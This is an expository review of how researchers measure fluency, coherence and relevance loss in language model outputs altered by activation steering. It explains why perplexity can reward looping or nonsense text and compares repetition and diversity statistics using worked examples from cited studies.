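# Measuring Fluency and Coherence Loss in Steered Language Model Outputs

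## What steering changes in a text and what counts as damage

Steering pushes a language model's output toward a chosen trait, which may be a value such as compassion, a persona, a writing style or a topic. The most studied form, activation steering, changes the model's internal state as it generates text, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. This method takes little compute, and an operator can adjust its strength. Steering too strongly damages the text, causing repeated words, broken sentences and answers that stray from the question. Comparing two steering methods, or choosing a strength for one, therefore requires measuring this damage as well as the trait.

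### The steering operation

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The text so far passes through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer outputs a long list of numbers, the activation, and the end of the stack converts the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it and starts again. Steering changes the list partway up the stack:

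h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector (with as many entries as h) and α is the steering strength.

Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They collect texts that show the trait and texts that lack it, record the model's activations on both sets, average each set and subtract one average from the other (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built a compassion vector from 50 emotionally difficult user messages, each with a compassionate and a dismissive reply from the same model. They fitted a classifier to the two sets, but the resulting direction was close to the difference of means. Adding the vector to a model with standing instructions to be dismissive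 raised its compassion score to between 71 and 78 out of 100 at the best settings.

A large α can remove most of the prompt's influence, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the steering vector is v = (0, 3). With α = 1, the result is (2, 4), and the first number, which steering did not change, is still a good part of it. With α = 10, the result is (2, 31). Real models rescale activations to a standard size before reading them, which turns (2, 31) into roughly (0.06, 1.00), so almost everything that came from the prompt is gone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the general version for a standard transformer steered at every position. As α grows, the next-token probabilities approach values that depend only on v. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of whether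 they would make a good sentence.

Damage begins well before that limit. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training confines activations to a limited region, and that the later layers reliably decode only activations in or near it. In this account, an activation stays close to the region after a small push along v but leaves it after a large one. Xu and colleagues assume that the region exists and have not observed it, but the curves they derive from this assumption fit their measurements well.

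Steering usually has a workable range between too little and too much. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, most tokens gain probability as the steering strength α rises, reach a peak and then decline, and tokens unrelated to the trait peak earlier than related ones. So the trait gets stronger for a while before the probabilities collapse onto a few words. They found the same rise and fall in tests on eleven language models. Even weak steering does some damage, though. Near α = 0, the loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss.

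Different papers measure steering strength on different scales. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that α = 1 equals the average difference between compassionate and dismissive replies. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) steers toward emotions, and text features for most emotions stayed stable only up to a strength of about 0.15 or 0.2. The effect of a given strength also depended on how many layers received the vector.

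### Fluency, coherence, relevance and target score

The target score measures how strongly the output shows the trait that steering was meant to produce. Three other properties describe the text apart from that trait: fluency is how well formed and natural the language is, regardless of content; coherence is whether the text makes sense as a whole; and relevance is whether it addresses the prompt.

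In this example, a user tells a model steered toward compassion that their dog died yesterday and that they cannot concentrate at work. Each of these invented replies fails one criterion and passes the other three.

| Invented reply | What fails |
|---|---|
| "I so sorry for you dog. Is okay you ask boss for day off, grief it take time." | Fluency |
| "I'm so sorry about your dog. Stay home today, because going in today is what will help you. It hurts this much because you hardly knew him." | Coherence |
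| "I'm so sorry your operation is next week. Anyone would be frightened. Is there someone who can sit with you that morning?" | Relevance |
| "Request a day of leave. If your manager declines, do routine tasks first and postpone meetings." | Target score |

Researchers draw these lines in different places. Herbster and colleagues define coherence as fluency, structure and grammaticality, so the second reply might lose very little on their scale. It should lose a good deal under *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which requires internal logical consistency as well as fluency and scores relevance separately. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) judges coherence in the context of the question and penalizes hallucination, so its coherence score partly reflects relevance and factual accuracy. Two of the most careful evaluations, *On The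 Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), use a judge model to score the trait, fluency and instruction-following separately. Neither scores coherence separately, so a fluent, kind, on-topic reply that contradicts itself could in principle get full marks in both.

### The forms damage takes

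Looping is the easiest kind of damage to spot. Izawa and colleagues print answers about household recycling from a model that they both instructed and steered to be humorous. As the steering strength rises, the jokes give way to "like, like, like", with almost no content words in between. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that steering lowers the probability of the continuations that would otherwise be most likely, and the model then falls back on repetitive sequences. Herbster and colleagues found that adding the same vector to every token also made a model reuse its earlier sentences and phrases over several turns of a conversation, which a test of single replies would miss.

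Early stopping is harder to recognise as damage, because a short answer may be a good one. *VERS* (2026) describes steering that removes expressions of doubt from a reasoning model's answers, which should make them shorter. But the method adds its vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer, and every later token is computed from the altered states, so the accumulated edits could also have made the model's output collapse and end early. *VERS* checked for this by tracking the answers from start to finish. Steering removed 99 to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition fell as the answers went on. A random vector of the same norm, added in the same places, left doubt close to its unsteered level. These results make collapse an unlikely explanation for the short answers.

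Steering can also scramble words. Xu and colleagues give an example for a restaurant review: "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also describes repeated punctuation, placeholder fragments and formatting that continues without any content.

When steered text drifts off topic, its language stays intact. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that steering grammatical tense and aspect, which should not affect the topic, caused changes ranging from small alterations to a completely different topic. Similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered output (higher is closer) averaged 0.56 when the model wrote a sentence freely, and 0.69 and 0.77 on two tasks where examples in the prompt constrained it. Bas and Novak steered toward 50 behaviours and measured a mean relevance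 of 44.0 out of 100. With plain instructions in the prompt, mean relevance was 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they tried.

Grammatical text that makes no sense is the hardest kind of damage for a measure to detect. Before the humorous answers about recycling start to loop, their sentences are mostly grammatical but don't form a coherent answer. A comparison to a sport turns into a comparison to a sitcom, then Bruce Willis is mentioned, and none of it relates to the recycling bins.

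Some of the damage in a steered text would have been there without steering. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model writes long fiction in the style of Joseph Conrad by continuing from its own output. Steering is meant to keep the story to a planned arc on the Beaufort wind scale. The failures included narrative drift, incoherent language and passages where the narrator started talking like a chatbot. In one set of runs, a judge model marked 65% of passages as degenerate under constant steering and 50% without steering. Bad text also leads to more bad text. Without any intervention, 82% of continuations were judged clean after clean passages, compared with 28% after degenerate ones.

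### When the change is the point

Subtracting an unsteered baseline accounts for damage that was already there, but not for changes that steering was supposed to make. For example, the instructions used to build Izawa and colleagues' "passionate" persona vector call for exclamation points, rallying phrases, vivid metaphors and "punchy sentences". A coach's reply that runs "You can do this. One call. One page. You can do this." repeats itself and uses very short sentences, as the operator wanted. A count of repeated phrases goes up for this reply, but it also goes up for a damaged output that loops, such as "You can do this you can do can do this can do".

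A surface feature can be both part of the intended trait and a sign of breakdown. Izawa and colleagues found many words in full capitals and few line breaks in low-coherence outputs, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, and they suspect that steering had amplified emotional intensity. Capitals would suit a rallying cry, but in these outputs they were also a symptom of breakdown. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, met a similar problem when they steered models away from their default assistant persona. At the extreme, two of the three models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. That style would be damage to someone who wanted a plain-spoken economist, but a finding to someone studying the far end of that direction. Output quality also degraded at high enough strengths in one of their tests, so steering in the same direction can produce both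 odd style and real breakdown.

The choice of baseline determines how much of the intended change is counted as damage. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate efficacy (did the target property change?) from specificity (did only that property change?) and measure specificity as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's. Yang and colleagues also compare with the unsteered model. This works well for properties the trait should not affect, such as arithmetic. For style, it can count the intended persona as damage, since a measure that penalizes exclamation marks will record a loss for a persona that uses them, however well the steering worked. Macocco and colleagues allow for this in one of their measures, the shift in the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They write that a small shift is generally desirable when the intervention is not aimed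 at style. Herbster and colleagues use a fairer comparison, an unsteered model whose instructions already ask for the trait, so that any effect of the trait itself, in their case compassion, is present in both texts.

The opposite mistake is to count damage as success. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* warns that automated safety classifiers may score degenerate output as successfully steered. A target score alone can include this error, so it needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

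### Four kinds of measure and the tradeoff curve

Four kinds of measure are in common use. Perplexity is computed from the probabilities that a language model, called the scoring model, assigns to the finished text, and predictable text has low perplexity. Repetition statistics count how often words or phrases recur. Human ratings come from people who read the outputs and score, for example, how easy they are to understand. Judge scores come from a language model prompted to rate the outputs against a written rubric.

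Any of the four can supply one axis of a tradeoff curve, which plots text quality against the target score, with one point for each steering strength. Izawa and colleagues print single example answers with both scores, which is enough to trace two rough curves. They also requested both personas in the instructions, so the trait is already present at α = 0. The "loser" persona is a defeatist who expects to fail.

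| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The loser curve starts high on the left and runs down to the right. Its first step raises the trait score by 35 points and lowers coherence by 19, while its last step raises the trait score by less than one point and lowers coherence by 16. The humorous curve drops almost straight down and then bends back to the left, because the text becomes too incoherent to be funny. Bas and Novak found that this bend was typical across their 50 behaviours. As steering strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance only fell.

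Herbster and colleagues use a quality gate to choose a strength from such a curve, taking the highest trait score among settings that keep at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model instructed to show the trait. For the single loser answers, with α = 0 as the reference, the gate is a coherence score of about 80.6, and no steered answer reaches it. With a gate of 50, every answer up to α = 2 would pass. But the steered loser answers are full of "you know" and sentences that trail away, which is also how a defeated person talks, and the coherence score does not show how many points were lost because of these features.

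## Perplexity and why it can reward broken text

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Macocco and colleagues call it the de facto standard for checking fluency in steering research. Scrambled text has high perplexity, so researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing. But text that repeats the same phrase over and over is even easier to predict than good prose, so badly broken text can have the lowest perplexity.

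### The calculation

At each position in the text, the scoring model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the calculation uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.01 has 4.61, and one with probability 1 has 0.

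Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, which add up to about 4.61. The mean is 1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.16. On average, the scoring model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step.

Some papers leave out the exponential and report the mean surprisal, which they call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Herbster and colleagues do this because they find that the way cross-entropy scales with steering strength is easier to interpret. The exponential stretches the upper end of the scale. A rise from 2 to 3 nats raises perplexity from 7 to 20, but a rise from 5 to 6 nats raises it from 148 to 403.

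### Three quantities with one name

Papers on steering use the word perplexity for three different measurements, which vary in who wrote the text and which model scores it.

In the first, the steered model scores a fixed reference text, such as a set of encyclopedia articles, with steering switched on. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) splits the logarithm of this perplexity into two parts: how unpredictable the reference text is, and how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The text is the same for every model, so only the second part can change. Because the steered model doesn't choose the words, it cannot improve this score by looping, but the score is also only indirect evidence about what the model writes. Successful steering can also look like damage, since a model steered toward joy should assign a lower probability to neutral encyclopedia prose.

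Perplexity on reference text depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers two-way questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its log-perplexity is −a ln c − (1−a) ln(1−c). A model that is right 90% of the time at 99% confidence therefore has a perplexity of 1.60, which is worse than the 1.53 of a model that is right 85% of the time at 85% confidence. They also trained a model to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. Across saved checkpoints, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 on strings of the lengths seen in training. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Steering can change a model's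 confidence, so a change in its perplexity on reference text need not mean that its best guesses have become better or worse.

For the second quantity, the model writes with steering on and then scores its own output with steering off. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) does this with a small Llama model. Mean perplexity was 2.27 for unsteered replies, 2.48 with plain steering toward several values, and 2.60 with a correction that keeps the values from interfering with one another. These perplexities are low partly because the model is scoring text much like its own. They show how far steering has moved the output from what the model would otherwise write, including the change the operator wanted.

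The third quantity comes from an outside model. Macocco and colleagues score every output with OLMo2-13B, a model they did not steer, because they do not know in advance how each method affects the steered model's own probabilities. An outside scorer also puts outputs from several steered models on one scale. But it may assign low probability to good text that is unlike its training data, and a different scorer would give different numbers. A steered model should not score its own output with steering still on, because the vector that pushed the text toward a word also raises the probability the model gives that word.

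Perplexity also depends on whether the scorer's input includes the prompt. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* scores only the reply, cut off at 1,024 tokens, so a reply about the wrong topic isn't penalized for being irrelevant. Herbster and colleagues include the instructions and the question as context but average over only the reply's tokens.

Context can greatly change a text's perplexity. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a model continue quotations from technical Wikipedia articles, then collected six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. In context, such a stretch has a perplexity of at most 1.11. When they scored the genetics stretches without the preceding text, the average perplexity was about 8.5. However, including context also lowers the perplexity of text copied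 from the prompt. Across their four subjects, 21% of the predictable stretches repeated part of the prompt. A steered reply that repeats the question would therefore score well.

The scorer's context can also make perplexity partly a measure of the steered trait. Herbster and colleagues include instructions to be compassionate in that context, which makes compassionate wording more predictable and cold wording less predictable. In their compassion tests, cross-entropy was lowest at the steering strengths they had selected for high compassion and acceptable coherence. This is reassuring about those strengths, but cross-entropy here partly measures compassion, so a fluent but dismissive reply would also score badly.

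### Why a loop scores well

Suppose a steered reply is 100 tokens long. The first 10 tokens average 4.0 nats, then the model starts to loop and the other 90 average 0.1 nats, a probability of about 0.9 each. The total is 40 + 9 = 49 nats, so the mean is 0.49 and the perplexity is about 1.6. Ordinary text at 2.7 nats per token has a perplexity of about 15. If lower is better, the broken reply scores about nine times better than ordinary text, and the gap widens as the loop continues. At 1,000 tokens, the reply's perplexity would be about 1.15.

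The looping tokens add little to perplexity because language models learn to continue patterns in their context. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied generation without steering and found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones. When GPT-2 Large continued web pages by beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, its text had a repetition rate of 28.94% and a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for human text. Sampling from the model's full range of probabilities produced incoherent text with a higher perplexity than human text. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a good generation method should match the perplexity of human writing rather than minimize it.

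Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times. Mean perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8 and did not rise for any passage, although a reader would have judged every passage worse. The repetition also made the passages longer, which tends to lower perplexity by itself.

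Macocco and colleagues show the same problem in outputs from their experiments, where "carrot" was one of the target concepts. The table gives shortened versions of the five outputs they print and adds the mean surprisal.

| Output | Kind of text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot…" | Loop | 4.29 | 1.46 |
| "The carrot is a good source of beta-carotene…" | Plain, correct prose | 5.15 | 1.64 |
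| "London is known for its financial district…" | Factual sentence with a population figure | 14.41 | 2.67 |
| "…a young rabbit with velvety black eyes…" | Opening of a story | 17.47 | 2.86 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | Short, well-formed question | 50.31 | 3.92 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity and a grammatical question has the highest. A researcher who accepted only outputs with perplexity below 20 would keep the loop and discard the question. Macocco and colleagues attribute the middle scores in the table to complexity. The prose about carrots has simple sentences and common words, while the other two have richer vocabulary and structure. The question scores badly because "carrot" is an unlikely word after "the sound of the", and because such a short sentence gives the scoring model little context. The London and rabbit outputs never mention carrots, but perplexity doesn't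 measure this because its calculation doesn't include the target concept. Across all of Macocco and colleagues' experiments, perplexity had no correlation with a judge model's fluency ratings.

### Length, punctuation, vocabulary and the trait

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the first tokens, which have little or no context, are the hardest to predict and make up a larger share of the average. Wang and colleagues found that most texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, even though all the texts came from the same well-edited articles, and that values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one of their examples, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately. Scored together, they have a perplexity of 60.6, rather than the roughly 107 expected if context made no difference, because the first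 sentence helps the model predict the second. A steering method that shortens replies can therefore raise mean perplexity even if the sentences are no worse.

Punctuation affects perplexity most in short texts. A full stop at the end of a finished sentence is easy to predict, so it lowers the average. Four words at 4 nats each, followed by a full stop at 0.5 nats, have a perplexity of 27. Without the full stop, the perplexity is 55. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from their passages, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690, and that change does make text harder to read. But a persona that writes like someone texting a friend would often leave out the last full stop on purpose.

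Rare words raise perplexity even when they are well chosen. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about each concept and found that the resulting prose was ornate and had higher perplexity. One model, asked to describe a sound with socks as its topic, wrote, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Wuhrmann and colleagues found that the stretches of text with the highest perplexity outside their original context still made sense. Stock phrases lower perplexity. The predictable stretches that Wuhrmann and colleagues found included legal disclaimers, web-page code and passages that the model had memorised.

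The trait can raise perplexity in the same way. If a persona replaces 5 words out of 50 with characteristic ones whose surprisal is 6 nats instead of 2.7, perplexity rises from about 15 to about 21 even though the text is undamaged. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward particular human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 against 13.98 without steering and calls the degradation minimal. Slight scrambling could cause this difference of about 0.14 nats per token, but so could fluent sentences about values that the unsteered model mentions less often. *VISPA* also reports reply length, repetition and a gibberish rate, which help narrow down the cause.

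### What averages hide

Average perplexity over many outputs depends heavily on how it is calculated. If nine replies have a perplexity of 10 and one scrambled reply has a perplexity of 1,000, the mean is 109, which exaggerates the one bad reply, and the median is 10, which hides it. Averaging the surprisals and then taking the exponential gives about 16.

Wang and colleagues' original passages had a mean perplexity of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few extreme texts dominated the mean. When they repeated the last token of each passage once, perplexity rose, as it should, in 70% of the passages, but the mean fell from 412 to 235. The choice between mean and median matters much less for the two steering methods in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering*, where the corrected method is 0.12 worse by the mean and 0.19 worse by the median.

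Averaging perplexity over inputs that respond differently to steering can also hide damage. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) steers several layers at once and scores the text with GPT-2 Medium. With two of its layer-selection methods, perplexity rose steeply once steering covered three or more layers, mostly on a task about wanting to create allies. Averages over the whole test set were generally lower than averages over the inputs that steering could change, because the full set also included inputs on which steering had almost no effect. Another method kept perplexity flat, but only because it steered too weakly to have much effect.

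Averaging within a single text can also hide a mistake. If 999 tokens of a long answer each have a loss of 0.01 nats and one wrong token has a loss of 10, the mean is 0.02 and the perplexity is 1.02. A misplaced "not" can therefore reverse the advice in a long reply and hardly change its perplexity. Veličković and colleagues proved a strict version of this for a common class of language models whose task is to copy a string of bits. If such a model can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly, although the log-perplexity of the right answer approaches zero as the strings get longer. The proof changes one bit of a long string. That change barely affects the model's probabilities, so the model writes the old bit, and the loss from this one error shrinks when divided by the length. Their result concerns tasks with one correct answer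 rather than steered prose, but perplexity averages over length in both cases.

### Nonsense that scores like human writing

Franca and Tong tested how low perplexity could get on text that makes no sense. Their paper is about diffusion language models, which write by refining many tokens at once. It is generally too hard to compute the probability that such a model assigns to a finished text, so researchers usually score the output with GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong built four text generators from simple counts of common words and phrases, with no training and no access to the scorer. The table compares these generators with human web text and three trained models, all at a length of 1,024 tokens.

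| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 |
| The 400 most common tokens in order, over and over | 19.6 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 |
| A trained model that writes from left to right | 35.3 |
| 512 random common tokens, followed by an exact copy | 40.8 |
| Random common five-token phrases | 60.7 |
| Random draws from the 64 most common tokens | 99.9 |
| MDLM, a trained diffusion model | 110.5 |

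The list of 400 common tokens begins with commas, full stops, "the" and "of", and it never forms a sentence. Its perplexity is low for much the same reason as the loop's. The list starts again after 400 tokens, so the last 624 of the 1,024 tokens are copies. If those copies had an average loss of 0.1 nats, the first 400 tokens could average nearly 7.5 nats, which is very poor, and the perplexity would still be 19.6. On a second collection of shorter texts, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human writing.

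Franca and Tong also show that a generator gets the lowest possible score by always writing the scorer's single most probable text. A model that matched the scorer's probabilities exactly, and so wrote more varied text, would score worse. Strong steering can unintentionally produce both features that give these generators low scores, a small set of common words and exact copying.

### What perplexity does detect

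Perplexity is still useful as an easy way to flag possible problems. The scorer needs only one pass over each text, with no human raters or rubric, and the same model and settings give the same number each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. It also catches word salad that does not repeat itself. Random draws from the 64 most common tokens scored 99.9, about six times the value for human text.

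In several steering experiments, perplexity rose where other evidence also pointed to damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that perplexity and repetition both worsened sharply beyond the chosen strength when it steered models away from toxicity and toward fear or sadness. The repetition evidently did not make the text predictable enough to lower perplexity. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models to judge an argument by its logical form, perplexity stayed close to normal at the best strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, and worsened clearly only from 0.8 upward.

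Perplexity can also help find the cause of damage. In the experiments that steered several layers, perplexity stayed flat when the total size of the push was roughly constant, however many layers shared it. The damage therefore came mainly from the pushes adding up, not from the number of layers.

Perplexity can even reflect the order of sentences. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) shuffled the sentences of a short explanation of a credit decision, and its perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89. Shuffling leaves length and repeated words unchanged, so neither can explain the rise. But without the original text for comparison, a perplexity of 22.89 would look normal.

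### Testing the repairs

One fix is to set a lower limit on perplexity as well as an upper one, which follows from Holtzman and colleagues' advice to aim for the perplexity of human text. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence for the lower limit. In 200-token texts generated with a small GPT-2 model, repetition fell almost linearly as cross-entropy rose, and repeats of long phrases nearly vanished above a perplexity of about 8. Very high perplexity went with incoherence, so Basu and colleagues designed a method that holds perplexity at a chosen level during generation.

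A perplexity range of 8 to 30 would reject the invented loop at 1.6, but it misclassifies some of the real examples. It rejects the plain prose about carrots and the short question along with the carrot loop, and it accepts the endless list of common tokens at 19.6. Applying the range to an average is worse, because a loop at 1.6 and a scrambled reply at 140 have a mean surprisal of 2.7 nats, the same as ordinary text. The limits therefore have to apply to each output separately and should come from good text of similar length and style, scored by the same model. Even then, a value inside the range only means that the text is about as predictable as good writing.

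Another fix is to report perplexity with a measure of variety. *From One to Many* (2024), a study of reducing toxic output in several languages, reports perplexity with the share of distinct words and short phrases, and treats low perplexity with low variety as a sign of repetition. This catches simple loops, but much depends on the measure of variety. Research on diffusion models often uses unigram entropy, which is high when a text uses many different tokens about equally often. The list of 400 tokens scores 5.93 on this measure and human text scores 5.48, so the nonsense counts as more varied than the real writing.

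Cedro and Martens combine the two measures into one number, the Fluency-Diversity Rate:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = (Dist₂)² / ln(perplexity)

Dist₂ is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Squaring it increases the penalty for repetition, and the logarithm keeps very high perplexities from dominating the result. A higher rate is better. Cedro and Martens compare a flowing explanation of a credit decision with a repetitive list of the same facts. The list has much lower perplexity (4.65 against 15.10), but it also has lower Dist₂ (0.62 against 0.92). Its rate is 0.25, against 0.31 for the flowing explanation, so the flowing explanation ranks higher, as they intended.

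The rate also works for the list of 400 tokens. The text's 1,024 tokens form 1,023 pairs, but only 400 are distinct, so Dist₂ is 0.39 and the rate is about 0.05.

The rate fails on a text that Cedro and Martens wrote to show the weakness of standard measures. The text is grammatical but empty, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." Its Dist₂ of 0.94 and perplexity of 17.37 give a rate of 0.31, the same as for the good explanation. Steered text that wanders from one grammatical sentence to another could also score well.

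The formula also works poorly when perplexity is close to 1, because the logarithm in the denominator is then close to zero. Cedro and Martens do not expect perfectly predictable text in open-ended writing, but the rate becomes misleading well before that point. If every token in a reply had a probability of 0.9 or more, as in the text that Wuhrmann and colleagues collected, the reply's log-perplexity would be at most 0.105. With 95% of its word pairs distinct, its rate would be at least 8.6, more than 25 times that of the good explanation, and a recited software licence could reach such a value.

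All of these scores also evaluate one text at a time, so none of them gets worse if a model gives the same reply to every prompt. Very strong steering makes replies more alike because it removes most of the prompt's influence. Franca and Tong suggest an adjustment for researchers who still need perplexity for comparison with older results. They line up many outputs, measure the entropy of the tokens at each position, and divide perplexity by the exponential of that entropy. This greatly lowers the score for varied outputs but leaves it unchanged for a model that always writes the same text. But the adjusted score can also fall when tokens within a text depend rigidly on one another, such as when the second half of each text copies the first.

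## Statistics of repetition and variety

Looping lowers perplexity, so researchers need another way to detect it. The simplest is to count how often words and phrases recur. These counts require no scoring model or raters, and looping outputs score worst on them. But most of these counts cannot distinguish scrambled text from good prose, and their values change with the length of the text.

### Five measures and two texts about carrots

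The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. ("Token" here means one occurrence of a word, not a language model's unit of text.) Two of the outputs that Macocco and colleagues print make a good test of this ratio. The loop, shortened to five rounds of "carrots are carrot", has 15 words, 3 of them different, for a ratio of 0.20. The plain prose consists of "The main part of the plant is the root" and a longer sentence about carrots and beta-carotene. It has 24 words, 14 of them different, for a ratio of 0.58. If capitalized and lowercase forms counted as different words, the ratios would be 0.27 and 0.67.

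Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, divided by the total number. Distinct-2 is therefore the Dist₂ of the Fluency-Diversity Rate. The repeated n-gram rate is the complement of distinct-n:

repeated n-gram rate = 1 − (different n-grams / all n-grams)

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues used this rate with n = 4 in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2020), where they trained models to repeat themselves less. Word pairs such as "of the" recur in any good text, but four-word sequences seldom do, so the four-word rate mainly measures repeated phrases.

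Word entropy also takes account of how often each word occurs:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are w. The loop has an entropy of 1.10 nats, which is what 3 equally common words would give. The prose has 2.48 nats, equivalent to about 12 such words. Entropy can detect that a text repeats one word too often even when the type-token ratio looks acceptable. In a 100-word reply where "like" occurs 50 times and 50 other words occur once each, the type-token ratio is 0.51, close to that of the carrot prose. But the entropy is 2.65 nats, equivalent to only about 14 equally common words, although the reply contains 51 different ones.

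The compression ratio is the size of a text in bytes divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a string that occurred earlier with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so a loop shrinks much more than ordinary prose. The ratio doesn't require choosing an n-gram length, and it also detects repeated paragraphs. It works poorly on texts as short as the carrot examples, because the fixed overhead of a compressed file makes up much of the compressed size.

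The table shows the other four measures for both texts and for a jumbled version of the prose: "Root a the is vitamin of main the which source carrot is the part a of beta-carotene good is plant a source the of."

| Measure | Loop | Plain prose | Same prose, jumbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Repeated 4-gram rate | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
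| Word entropy (nats) | 1.10 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

All four measures separate the loop from the prose, but none gives the jumbled version a worse score than the prose. The type-token ratio and entropy ignore word order. Distinct-2 improves because the original prose uses "is a" and "source of" twice each, and the jumbling broke up both pairs. These measures can stand in for fluency only when texts fail mainly by repetition. That was the case in Macocco and colleagues' experiments, where steering often made models repeat the target concept and the type-token ratio correlated at 0.81 with judged fluency.

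### Repetition within one output and sameness across outputs

A model can also repeat itself by giving nearly the same reply to every prompt. Whether a count detects this depends on how researchers combine the outputs. If a model gives the same 50-word reply to ten prompts, and no pair of words recurs within that reply, distinct-2 is a perfect 1.00 for each output. Pooling the ten outputs before counting lowers it to 0.10. Macocco and colleagues average the type-token ratios of individual outputs, so their figure measures only repetition within outputs.

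*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which evaluates methods for putting a model's activations into words, reports repetition within an output separately from repetition across outputs. It looks for repeated 4-grams within each output, and it flags any output that is identical to the output for a different input, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The second check misses near-duplicates, even those that differ by a single word.

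Macocco and colleagues detect near-copies by comparing meanings. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. They measure sameness as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

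Successful topic steering raises this average similarity between outputs even when the text is healthy. Among the example outputs, the sentence about London and the story about a rabbit have a similarity of −0.06. The plain prose about carrots and the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" have a similarity of 0.43, although both are well formed and their wording is quite different. Steering every output toward carrots would produce many pairs like the second. The carrot loop has a similarity of 0.47 with the plain prose, only slightly higher than the question's 0.43, so the average cannot distinguish outputs that are alike because they share a topic from outputs that are alike because they are broken.

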